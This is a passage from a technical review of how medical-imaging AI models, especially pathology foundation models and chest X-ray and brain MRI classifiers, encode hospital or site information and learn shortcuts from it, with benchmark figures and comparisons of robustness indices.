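### Do newer models lose less?

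The closest recent repeat of the comparison concerns microsatellite instability. *Calibration-Aware Patient-Level Prediction of Source-Defined MSIMUT Status in Colorectal Cancer* (Özkan Vardar and Vardar, 2026) used embeddings from the foundation model Phikon for 360 TCGA patients, 65 of whom had tumours labelled "microsatellite unstable or highly mutated" in the source archive.

The model's AUROC was 0.915 with random folds and 0.867 with sites kept apart. A classifier that received only the site code scored 0.586. Separating the sites removed about 12% of the model's advantage over guessing, so most of its accuracy didn't depend on training with images from the same hospitals. This fits the earlier finding that microsatellite instability can still be predicted well when sites are kept apart.

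However, the 0.867 may still be too high because of a different shortcut. The tiles came from an archive that its creators had already divided into a training part and a test part. In the training part, they had randomly discarded tiles from stable tumours until both categories had 46,704. Since there were only 39 patients in the unstable category and 221 in the stable one, this left very different numbers of tiles per patient:

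| Part of the archive | Tiles per unstable case | Tiles per stable case |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 1,200 | About 210 |
| Test | About 1,090 | About 950 |

For each number in the embedding, the classifier received the average and the maximum over a patient's tiles. The maximum tends to rise with the number of tiles, so the classifier's predictions might have depended partly on tile count. Separating hospitals wouldn't prevent this, because the training and test folds could still both contain patients from the archive's training part.

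When Özkan Vardar and Vardar trained only on the archive's training part and tested on its test part, the AUROC fell to 0.788. In that test, the number of tiles alone predicted barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.517. Some of the drop may also have come from training on fewer unstable cases, 39 instead of about 52.

Researchers can also train on slides from every site, so that no stain is unfamiliar, and calculate the AUROC separately for each site, comparing its positive patients only with its own negative ones. A network that recognises only the site would score 0.5.

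Steiner, Arango-Argoty and colleagues trained probes for five foundation models on patients with 32 cancer types (*When Are Multimodal Predictions Biologically Supported?*, 2026). They calculated the AUROC first across all test patients and then within TSS codes that had at least five positive and five negative patients.

| Prediction | AUROC, all patients | AUROC within TSS codes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
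| High number of mutations | 0.84–0.88 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.19–0.24 |
| TP53 mutation | 0.78–0.82 | 0.73–0.79 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Older age | 0.65–0.70 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.07–0.12 |

The large losses for mutation count and age combine the effects of site and cancer type, as Steiner and colleagues acknowledge. Each TSS code contains one cancer type, so comparing patients within a code prevents the probe from using either. Melanomas, for instance, usually have many more mutations than thyroid cancers, so a probe can score well across all patients by telling the two apart.

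They therefore also looked at the 10% of patients with the highest scores within cancer types. For mutation count and age, all five models gave high scores disproportionately to patients from certain sites, even after allowing for differences in the label. Four of the five did the same for TP53. The predictions evidently varied with the site for reasons beyond cancer type. This could reflect staining, or differences between patients that the label doesn't capture.

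The reported accuracy for TP53 largely persisted in both this analysis and Howard and colleagues' comparison, even though the two used different models and removed the influence of site in different ways. Site is therefore unlikely to account for most of that accuracy.

### Shortcuts that are the same at every site

A network can remain accurate when sites are kept apart and still rely on a shortcut. Preserved-site folds reveal a cue only if its link to the label varies between sites. If two biological traits usually occur together at every hospital, a network can predict one from the other and do equally well at new hospitals.

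A group led by Muhammad Dawood and Fayyaz Minhas examined this problem in more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, published in March 2026, accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models within narrower groups, such as patients with high-grade breast cancer. One of the university's examples is BRAF, for which accuracy held up in Howard and colleagues' comparison. BRAF mutations often accompany microsatellite instability, so a network can predict the mutation by detecting the instability, but it would then be unreliable for patients who have only one of the two.

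The group also compared the models with tumour grade, which pathologists already record. For some predictions, the models were just over 80% accurate, while grade alone reached about 75%. Most of that performance was therefore available without a network, and the difference between the two figures would be a better measure of what the network adds than its accuracy at new sites.

Steiner and colleagues found similar problems among 1,038 TCGA breast cancer patients, using traits that Dawood's group had identified as likely confounders. Across the five foundation models, the AUROC for TP53 mutations was 0.79 to 0.83 overall, but 0.64 to 0.69 among patients with oestrogen receptor-negative tumours. TP53 mutations are more common in these tumours, so part of the original accuracy came from recognising receptor status. Accuracy fell less in the other patient groups.

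The result was even clearer for CDH1, a gene that helps cells stick together. Its mutations are typical of lobular breast cancer, in which the cells often spread in single file. The models predicted the mutation with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.89 across all patients, but with only 0.49 to 0.54 among those with lobular tumours. They could recognise lobular cancer but barely tell which lobular tumours had the mutation. Training and testing on different hospitals would not reveal this, because CDH1 mutations are associated with lobular cancer wherever the patient is treated.

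## Do pathology foundation models still encode the site?

Researchers have recovered the site from the embeddings of every pathology foundation model in the comparisons below, often with more than 90% accuracy. The models differ much more in how strongly the site affects which tiles have similar embeddings. In some, a tile's nearest neighbours come mostly from the same hospital whatever the tissue shows, while in others they depend more on the tissue than on the hospital.

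### Why larger models were expected to help

KimiaNet was trained on about 7,000 slides, while Grisi and colleagues list 3.1 million for the foundation model Virchow2. A network that has seen stains from many laboratories might learn to ignore the differences between them. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues on this basis that models pretrained on slides from many laboratories and scanners should handle such variation better than a network trained on everyday photographs.

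But most of these models learn by self-supervised training, which uses no diagnoses. In a common form, software makes two altered copies of a tile, for instance by cropping it differently and shifting its colours. The network learns to give the two copies similar embeddings and other tiles different ones. Any feature that the copies share and other tiles lack helps it do this. The shape of the nuclei is one such feature, and the stain is another unless the colour shifts are large enough to hide it. Some methods also cover part of a tile and train the network to predict it from the rest, which is easier if the network encodes the stain.

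Nothing in this procedure marks the stain as irrelevant. Adding more hospitals gives the network more stains to tell apart, but doesn't necessarily make it ignore them. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) consider it a problem that models encode the site, because they doubt that site information can be removed afterwards without disturbing medical information. They also mention the view that this encoding is to be expected, since self-supervised methods are designed to capture any difference between images and slides from different hospitals do differ.

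### The first comparisons

*Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (Kömen, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) compared nine pretrained models on 210 squamous lung cancer slides from five TCGA sites. For most models, linear probes predicted a tile's site with over 90% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Each patient's tiles were all in either the training or the test data, so memorising patients could not explain this accuracy. Differences between the sites' patients may have raised it slightly, as 11 of Indivumed's 38 slides were of stage IIIB tumours, compared with three from the other four sites combined.

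Newer models, which had trained on more data, generally encoded the site more strongly. The ten directions in which UNI's embeddings varied most predicted the site almost as well as the full 1,024-number embeddings did.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten foundation models on tiles from five cancers (breast, colon, liver, stomach and squamous lung) and five TCGA sites. They took 10 slides from each available combination of cancer and site and 10 tiles from each slide, which made 2,000 tiles. They then used logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the cancer type and the site. Results for some of the models were:

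| Model | Cancer type accuracy | Site accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.83 | 0.993 |
| Phikon | 0.83 | 0.987 |
| Virchow2 | 0.79 | 0.957 |
| H-optimus-0 | 0.77 | 0.948 |
| UNI2-h | 0.75 | 0.960 |
| UNI | 0.71 | 0.956 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.71 | 0.934 |

For all ten models, the site was easier to predict than the cancer type. Models that were better at predicting one also tended to be better at predicting the other, and de Jong and colleagues ask whether the models' accuracy on cancer type comes from information about the site.

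The site can't directly account for much of Phikon-v2's 83% accuracy in predicting the cancer. The 2,000 tiles are split equally among 20 of the 25 possible combinations of site and cancer. A classifier that used only the site could do no better than predict one cancer for each site, which would be correct for five of the 20 combinations, or 25% of the tiles.

Another possible explanation is that some models were better at recognising individual slides. De Jong and colleagues used fivefold cross-validation but do not say whether they kept all the tiles from a slide in the same fold. If they divided the tiles at random, most test tiles came from slides that also had tiles in the training data, and a model could identify both the cancer and the site by recognising the slide. Kheiri and colleagues' results for single tiles show how large this effect can be.

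### Neighbours from the wrong organ

De Jong and colleagues' analysis of classification errors avoids that weakness. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns each tile the most common cancer type among the training tiles with the most similar embeddings. For each tile it misclassified, they checked where the neighbours with the wrongly predicted cancer type came from.

Suppose the classifier calls a breast cancer tile from Asterand "colon" because three of its five nearest neighbours show colon cancer. If the site had no influence, about one in five such colon neighbours would come from Asterand. If all three do, the tile's embedding is probably close to theirs because of the site. De Jong and colleagues call such neighbours same-center confounders. They analysed only breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five sites had supplied, so that the share expected by chance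 was always 20%.

Every model exceeded 20%. In Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest neighbours with the wrong cancer came from the same site as the tile.

Shared staining or scanning is the more plausible explanation for this. Tiles from the same slide can't explain it, because they all have the same cancer type and these neighbours have a different one. Similar patients are an unlikely explanation. Breast cancers from one hospital might resemble each other because of the patients it treats, but there is much less reason for them to resemble its colon cancers.

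The analysis covers only errors, so it doesn't show how often the site leads to one. The classifier also relies entirely on distances between embeddings, whereas a trained classifier can learn to disregard some of the numbers in an embedding. The researchers therefore checked logistic regression, a trained classifier, and found that it also misclassified the tiles that the nearest-neighbour method often got wrong because of the site more often than other tiles. That suggests the site affects both methods, but a tile with little recognisable tissue would also be difficult for both.

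### PathoROB

In June 2026, the two groups and their colleagues published PathoROB in *Nature Communications*. It is a public benchmark that measures how strongly the hospital affects foundation models. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, it contains about 100,000 tiles covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and the team used it to test 20 models.

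The tiles form four datasets. One shows lymph nodes with or without breast cancer, one shows six kinds of oesophageal tissue, and two come from TCGA. The larger comparison of TCGA sites has four cancer types from four sites, with 360 tiles for each combination. Because the combinations are equally common, knowing the site doesn't help predict the cancer type, or vice versa.

Linear probes identified the centre with an average accuracy of 88% to 98% across three of the datasets, depending on the model. None of the 20 models was fully robust. Larger models trained on more varied data did best, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text.

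The team also tested whether the site could cause errors in diagnosis. They trained linear probes to recognise the tissue while gradually strengthening the link between tissue and centre in the training data. Grisi and colleagues later reused this design. PathoROB reports the average drop in accuracy as a share of the accuracy without any link. For example, if accuracy falls from 90% without a link to 81%, 72% and 63% as the link gets stronger, the drops are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the average is 20%.

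One model confidently called a clearly malignant tile normal because it came from a hospital that the model had learned to associate with healthy tissue. A single tile can't show how common such mistakes are, but Kömen and colleagues had produced many of them in 2024. They trained probes on lymph node tiles in which all the cancer came from one Dutch hospital and all the normal tissue from another, then tested them on tiles with the hospitals reversed. Accuracy fell from over 90% with balanced training data to below the 50% expected from guessing. Newer models such as UNI and Virchow were slightly more robust than older ones when hospital and diagnosis were only partly linked, even though they encoded the site more strongly. However, the experiment used only 28 slides.

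Developers now report PathoROB scores for new models. Aignostics, a Berlin company whose researchers helped create the benchmark, uses it to promote its model, Atlas 2. Once developers use PathoROB scores to choose between versions of a model, the scores may improve more than the model's robustness at other hospitals.

### Two versions of the robustness index

Both de Jong and colleagues and the PathoROB team used a "robustness index" to measure how prominent the site is in the embeddings, but they calculated it differently, and the two scales are easy to confuse.

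Both versions look at the tiles with the most similar embeddings to a given tile and sort them into four groups. Suppose a tile has these 50 neighbours:

| Neighbours | Number |
|---|---|
| Same class, same site (SS) | 25 |
| Same class, other site (SO) | 5 |
| Other class, same site (OS) | 15 |
| Other class, other site | 5 |

The 2025 index from de Jong and colleagues divides the number of neighbours with the same class by the number from the same site:

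R = Σ(SS + SO) / Σ(SS + OS)

The sums run over all the tiles in the dataset. For this one tile, R is 30/40, or 0.75. A value of 1 means that class and site are equally prominent. In their dataset, de Jong and colleagues expected values between 1/4 and 4. The upper limit is about 4 because each cancer came from four sites on average, so even if a model ignored the site, about a quarter of the neighbours would come from the same site by chance.

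The PathoROB index, as Grisi and colleagues set it out, leaves out the neighbours that share both class and site, since either could explain why they are close:

RI = ΣSO / Σ(SO + OS)

The example gives 5/20, or 0.25. PathoROB's index runs from 0 to 1, and tissue class and site are equally prominent at 0.5. A score of 0.8 therefore means that the site dominates on the 2025 index but that the tissue class dominates on PathoROB's.

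The two indices always rank class and site in the same order, because R is above 1 and RI is above 0.5 exactly when SO is larger than OS. But the imbalance can look much larger on one index than on the other. Suppose that 45 of the 50 neighbours share both class and site, 1 shares only the class (SO), 3 share only the site (OS) and 1 shares neither. R is then 46/48, or 0.96, which looks almost balanced, while RI, the PathoROB index, is 1/4, half the value that would indicate balance.

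Tiles from the same slide affect the 2025 index similarly. Because they share both class and site, they add equally to the top and bottom of the fraction and pull it towards 1. If 9 of the 25 neighbours in the example were from the tile's own slide, excluding them would lower R from 0.75 to 21/31, or 0.68. PathoROB excludes these tiles, but de Jong and colleagues' definition does not.

On the 2025 index, Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, Phikon 0.84, UNI 0.88, and both UNI2-h and the original Virchow 0.93. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Yet logistic regression identified the site from Virchow2's embeddings with 95.7% accuracy, about the same as for UNI. A model's embeddings can therefore make the tissue more prominent and still encode the site.

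### What the indices leave out

PathoROB's index can depend on a small share of the tiles. The number of neighbours it considers is the median, across models, of the number that best predicts the biological class for each model. In Grisi and colleagues' tests on lymph nodes, this was only 11, and most of those neighbours shared both class and site. Between 54% and 90% of tiles, depending on the model, had no neighbour that the index could use, so they didn't count towards the score. In the larger TCGA dataset, where the number was 71, almost every tile counted.

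Neither index accounts for how far away the neighbours are or shows which tiles are most affected by the site. They also don't measure whether a particular diagnosis relies on the site, although models with a higher PathoROB index lost less accuracy in Grisi and colleagues' correlation experiments.

The indices also treat the site as one factor, although it combines staining, scanning and everything else that differs between hospitals. In an example from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), the scanner seems to matter most. The paper maps Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node tiles from five Dutch hospitals. Tiles from the three hospitals that had used the same model of scanner formed a single cluster. The other two hospitals had each used a different model, and the tiles from each formed a separate cluster. The stains at those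 two hospitals may also have been more distinctive, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Which models encode the site least?

Grisi and colleagues calculated the PathoROB index for 20 foundation models and, for comparison, a network trained on everyday photographs. Some of the results were:

| Model | Slides used in pretraining | Lymph node | TCGA | Oesophagus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | About 177,000 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
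| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| H0-mini | About 6,000 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| CONCH | About 21,000 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| MUSK | About 33,000 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Phikon-v2 | About 58,000 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Hibou-L | Over 1 million | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | None | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.88 |

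Filiot and colleagues tested ten models before fine-tuning them to reduce the effect of the site. They found that GenBio-PathFM was the most robust on average and the two Phikon models were the least robust.

The scores depend heavily on the dataset. Midnight-12k has the highest TCGA score in the table but is slightly below 0.5 on lymph nodes. Training only on TCGA slides may have helped its TCGA score, but it also did well on the oesophagus, and Phikon trained only on TCGA without a similar benefit. The photograph network beat 12 of the 20 pathology models on lymph nodes, but only one on TCGA. Its lymph node score doesn't make it a better choice for diagnosis, because it was less accurate than every pathology model at telling tumour from normal tissue.

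More training data seems to help, but not reliably. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarised PathoROB's results before their journal publication, gives a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness. Hibou-L was trained on over a million slides but had some of the lowest scores. H0-mini did well with about 6,000 slides, but its developers had trained it to imitate H-optimus-0, a much larger model trained on about 500,000.

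On TCGA, 19 of the 20 current models scored above 0.5. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) is therefore too sweeping about these models when it says that studies have found the centre and scanner more prominent than the biology regardless of the scale of the training data.

It is also unclear whether the variety of hospitals in the training data is what makes a model more robust. Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo (2025), in *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping*, point out that 85% of Virchow2's training slides came from one institution. They see this as a reason to seek more diverse data, but Virchow2 is among the most robust models. A collection dominated by one institution may give a network fewer differences between hospitals to learn. Virchow2's developers had also adapted the random image alterations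 used in training to suit tissue images, which might have reduced the influence of the stain.

Training with text might make models encode the site less, because captions usually describe the tissue and not the stain, so encoding the stain does little to help a network match images with captions. Carretero and colleagues found that, of the six models they tested, the two vision-language models, CONCH and KEEP, had the embeddings least tied to the site. In Grisi and colleagues' TCGA tests, the site could be predicted from a tile's neighbours in the embedding space 48% of the time for CONCH and 78% for Phikon-v2, compared with 25% for guessing.

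But not all vision-language models do well. MUSK scored below several image-only models on all three of Grisi and colleagues' datasets. PLIP, which learned from pathology images and text posted on Twitter, had the embeddings most closely tied to the site among the eight models that Meseguer and colleagues tested. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of text because the models also differ in size, training images and method, among other things.

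### Alternatives to the robustness index

Meseguer and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no diagnoses, the Foundation Model Silhouette Index (FM-SI). They average the embeddings of a slide's tiles and use t-SNE, a method for drawing maps of complex data, to place each slide on a flat map. Then they measure how tightly the slides from each hospital cluster. For each slide, a is its average distance to the other slides from its own hospital, and b is its average distance to those from the nearest other hospital:

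s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a slide is on average 2 units from the other slides of its own hospital and 5 units from the slides of the other hospital, s is (5 − 2)/5 = 0.6. The index is the average of s over all slides. A value near 0 means the hospitals overlap, and a value near 1 means they form separate clusters.

On 621 skin tumour slides from two Spanish hospitals, the index ranged from 0.028 for KEEP to 0.686 for PLIP. Its correlation with the 2025 robustness index was 0.89 in absolute value, so models that looked more site-bound on one measure generally did on the other too. However, t-SNE doesn't preserve all the original distances, and the index ignores diagnosis, so it can't separate differences in staining from differences in patients. If one hospital sent only benign tumours and the other only malignant ones, a model that separated the tumours perfectly by diagnosis would look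 completely site-bound.

Grisi and colleagues' alternative, the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa), uses the diagnosis and also takes account of distance. It is the measure of the disease's prominence that they used in their correlation experiments, and it gives every tile its own score:

CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO)

Here d_SO is a tile's average distance to the five nearest tiles of the same class from another site, and d_OS is its average distance to the five nearest tiles of another class from the same site. If these are 0.2 and 0.3, the score is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. A negative score means the site matters more than the class for that tile. Unlike the PathoROB index, the method keeps searching until it finds five tiles of each kind, so no tile drops out.

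This makes little difference to how the models rank, since the rank correlation between the typical CRoMa score and the PathoROB index was 0.93 to 0.95 in the three datasets.

This lets researchers see how much the scores vary within a model. Virchow2 and CONCH both had a median score of 0.20 on lymph nodes, but the site was at least as important as the class for 12.9% of tiles with Virchow2 and 22.5% with CONCH. For Hibou-L, the figure was 99.3%. Even the best models had some tiles where the site clearly mattered more than the class, and the average score of the worst tenth of tiles was negative for all 20 models in all three datasets.

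All of these scores except FM-SI depend on which biological classes the researchers choose. Tumour and normal tissue look very different, so the difference between them may well outweigh the differences between sites. Grisi and colleagues also used prostate biopsies to test four models that produce one embedding for a whole slide. When the classes were benign and cancerous, the median score was positive for only one model, PRISM. When they divided a larger set of biopsies into six grades, it was negative for all four. The two sets contained different biopsies, so the finer classes may not be the only reason. But a model that scores well on tumour versus normal tissue could still be dominated by the site when the task is to detect a mutation that barely changes how the tissue looks.

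## Does the same happen with X-rays, CT and MRI?

The same happens with at least X-rays and MRI. Classifiers can identify the source of a chest X-ray or a brain scan almost every time, and in experiments with X-rays, some disease predictions have relied on that source. There is less direct evidence for CT, and very little for the scans of TCGA's own patients.

### TCGA's own scans

The Cancer Imaging Archive (TCIA), a public collection of radiology images, distributes scans of many TCGA patients. It groups the scans by tumour type, for example TCGA-GBM for glioblastoma and TCGA-LGG for low-grade gliomas, which are slower-growing brain tumours. BraTS, an annual contest to outline brain tumours on MRI, reuses some of these scans. According to *Identifying the Best Machine Learning Algorithms for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2018), data from 11 of the contest's 19 contributing institutions came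 through TCIA.

A search found no study that trained a classifier to name the hospital from TCGA's radiology scans, as Howard and colleagues did with slides, though one may exist. The closest evidence is in *MRQy* (2020), for which Sadri, Janowczyk and colleagues wrote a program that checks the quality of MRI scans and ran it on 133 glioblastoma scans from seven TCGA sites. The program records 23 values for each scan. Ten come from the file header, such as the scanner's manufacturer and the size of the voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and 13 are computed from the image itself, such as contrast and noise.

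The researchers used these numbers, without site labels, to sort the scans into seven clusters. At six of the sites, 86% to 93% of the scans fell into the cluster that matched their site, and at the seventh 60% did. They then repeated the clustering on a version of the scans that another team had aligned, resampled to one voxel size, stripped of the skull and standardised in brightness. The share fell to 20% or less at six sites but was 70% at the remaining site.

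The sites clearly scanned their patients differently. Whether an image alone could identify the site is less clear, because almost half of the numbers came from the header. The processing also made voxel sizes uniform, and the processed files use a format that normally omits the manufacturer and field strength, so the clusters may have disappeared partly because that information was gone. A classifier trained to identify the site might still succeed even without clusters. BraTS scans go through similar processing. *Predicting survival of glioblastoma from automatic whole-brain and tumor segmentation* (2021) describes the 2020 set as a mixture of scans from several clinics and two magnet strengths, which the organisers had aligned, resampled and stripped of the skull.

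A shortcut also needs labels that differ between sites, and here the evidence is plain. Carré, Battistella and colleagues (2022), in *AutoComBat*, list where 243 of the brain tumour scans came from:

| Hospital | Glioblastoma | Low-grade glioma |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Ford | 46 | 52 |
| Thomas Jefferson | 14 | 16 |
| Case Western | 9 | 10 |
| MD Anderson | 25 | 0 |
| University of California, San Francisco | 22 | 0 |
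| St Joseph's, Phoenix | 0 | 29 |
| Four others | 19 | 1 |

Three hospitals sent both tumours in nearly equal numbers, and each of the others sent only one kind. Ranking these patients only by the proportion of glioblastomas among their hospital's cases would distinguish the two tumours with an AUROC of 0.82. Carré and colleagues used 232 of the scans to distinguish the same two tumours, and their training data included scans from every remaining hospital.

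*Towards robust radiomics and radiogenomics predictive models for brain tumor characterization* (2024) predicted mutations in the IDH genes, which are common in low-grade gliomas and rare in glioblastomas. MD Anderson supplied 19 patients to its training data and 3 to its test data, so a cue specific to that hospital could have helped with prediction in both. It is unknown whether any such model used a cue of this kind.

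### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Researchers found the same problem in X-rays before the main TCGA slide studies appeared. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained to identify the source of each X-ray was right for 22,050 of 22,062 test images from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana.

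The pneumonia label was also far more common at Mount Sinai, where it applied to 34.2% of X-rays, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of inpatients too unwell to travel to the X-ray department, whereas all of Indiana's were of outpatients. The labels also differed in meaning, because the software that extracted labels from Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility.

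A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.931 on a combined set of new X-rays from both. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, would score 0.861 on the combined set.

The network scored 0.815 at Indiana. Networks trained only on NIH data or only on Mount Sinai data scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, so there is no sign that combining the two hospitals' data made the network worse at a new hospital. But the 0.931 greatly overstated how well it could tell sick patients from healthy ones at any one hospital.

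To test the cause, the researchers built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the split of those cases between the hospitals varied. The "hospital alone" figures in the table follow from the pneumonia rates and are the scores a network would get if it recognised only the hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
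|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

This is the two-hospital shortcut described earlier, but with real images. The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network seemed to do, but none of the improvement carried over to Indiana. The apparent decline at Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for the most skewed set (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

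Training and testing at one hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images taken with portable machines came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards. The emergency department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

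### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected the disease very accurately from chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so an image's source perfectly predicted its diagnosis.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021) reproduced this set-up. The positive images were 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and the negative images came from the NIH collection. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Using a simpler network did not help, nor did using stricter labels that counted only patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19.

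The drop could have had other causes, so DeGrave and colleagues tested the network on edited images. Radiographers place a small marker, often a metal letter, in the corner of an X-ray to distinguish left from right, and the style varies between hospitals. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one. Comparison with 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches showed that the markers' effect was far larger than chance would explain.

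Patient position also affected the predictions. The shoulders were usually higher in the positive images, and moving them to the top corners of a negative image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about 700-fold. Because neither edit changed whether the patient had COVID-19, these tests are much more direct evidence of a shortcut than a probe would be. They show that the networks used these cues, but they involve very few images and don't measure how much of the networks' accuracy depended on the cues.

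The researchers also built a seemingly better dataset, with both positive and negative images from the Valencia region. Networks trained on it still did much worse on images from elsewhere. The negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, in different years, so using a single region didn't remove the link between source and diagnosis.

Such shortcuts depend on how a dataset was assembled. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four COVID-19 collections for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found them in COVIDx, which computer scientists had compiled, but not in the other three, which medical professionals had curated.

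### Brain scans

MRI scans have no marker in the corner, but their brightness values have no fixed scale and depend on the machine and its settings. In CT, a given value always stands for the same density, at least in principle. The strength of the MRI magnet, measured in tesla, and the timing of the radio pulses that produce the signal both affect noise and contrast.

In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model could tell which of two British studies, Cam-CAN or UK Biobank, a brain MRI scan came from. They used scans of 296 people from each study, matched for age and sex. The scanners should have been hard to tell apart, because both studies had used 3-tesla Siemens models with very similar settings. The researchers removed the skull from the images, corrected uneven brightness and aligned the brains. They then trained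 a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, which named the correct study 97% of the time.

Stretching the brain images to a common size raised the accuracy to 99%. Even maps showing only the estimated amount of grey matter at each point were enough to identify the study with 80% to 97% accuracy, depending on the software and alignment method. The merged clusters in the processed TCGA scans are therefore weak evidence that the hospital could no longer be identified.

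The researchers then trained classifiers to tell women from men and varied how sex was distributed between the studies. Stretching the brains removes size, one of the best clues to sex.

| Data | Accuracy, size kept | Accuracy, size removed |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, sexes balanced in each | 83% | 80% |
| 80% of one sex in one study, 20% in the other | 86% | 85% |
| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 95% | 99% |
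| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81% | 74% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78% | 62% |

In the third row, the classifier could predict sex just by recognising the study, and its accuracy matched that of the study classifier. Removing the best anatomical clue raised this misleading accuracy further but lowered accuracy on an unfamiliar study. In the last two rows, each classifier trained on a single study, so it couldn't learn to infer sex from the study, and the drops in accuracy reflect unfamiliar images.

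More recently, Rahbar (2026) examined whether foundation models add to the problem in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*. He used scans of 546 people from six sites in ABIDE, which pools brain scans from autism studies. He trained probes on two pretrained networks and on an untrained copy with random weights. His score runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy.

| Input to the probe | Site score |
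|---|---|
| Network pretrained on brain MRI | 0.95 |
| Network pretrained on CT | 0.93 |
| Untrained network | 0.96 |
| Scan shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, no network | 0.95 |

The last figure comes from a subset of 331 people. No probe for age, sex or autism scored above 0.41 on any layer of the three networks. The two pretrained networks evidently didn't need to learn the site from their training data, because a crude miniature of the scan was enough to identify it. That supports the caution about KimiaNet, whose embeddings could reveal the site even if its training didn't reward this.

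Rahbar left the skull in the scans and did little to align them, so his probes may have had easy cues such as head position. Removing the effects of age, sex and diagnosis left at least 95% of the site score intact, so these patient characteristics explain little of it. He cites an earlier study in which Yamashita and colleagues scanned the same people at several sites. They found that differences between the machines and differences between the people each site recruited were both about as large as the effects of the psychiatric disorders under study.

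The site can also be predicted from functional MRI, which tracks brain activity over time. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) identified sites well above chance from the embeddings of two foundation models, BrainLM and SwiFT. In one dataset, the most distinct site had used a General Electric scanner that collects data along a spiral path, while most of the others had used Siemens scanners that collect it line by line. Rahbar predicted the site without a neural network, with a score of 0.81, from measures of how activity in different brain regions rises and falls together.

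### Can the cues be cropped out?

Even after the markers are cropped out of an X-ray, a network can identify where it came from using the rest of the image. Zech and colleagues divided each NIH image into 49 regions and found that, on average, 36 of them were each enough for their network to identify NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tested this more thoroughly. They took 100,000 images from each of four public X-ray collections (NIH, CheXpert, MIMIC and PadChest), gave them the same size and file format, and trained networks to name the collection. The best network's average F1 scores were:

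| What the network received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Lung area, with the top corners blacked out | 0.99 |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 0.99 |
| Lung area, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 0.94 |
| Outlines of the organs only | 0.89 |
| Lung area, with all pixels shuffled | 0.63 |

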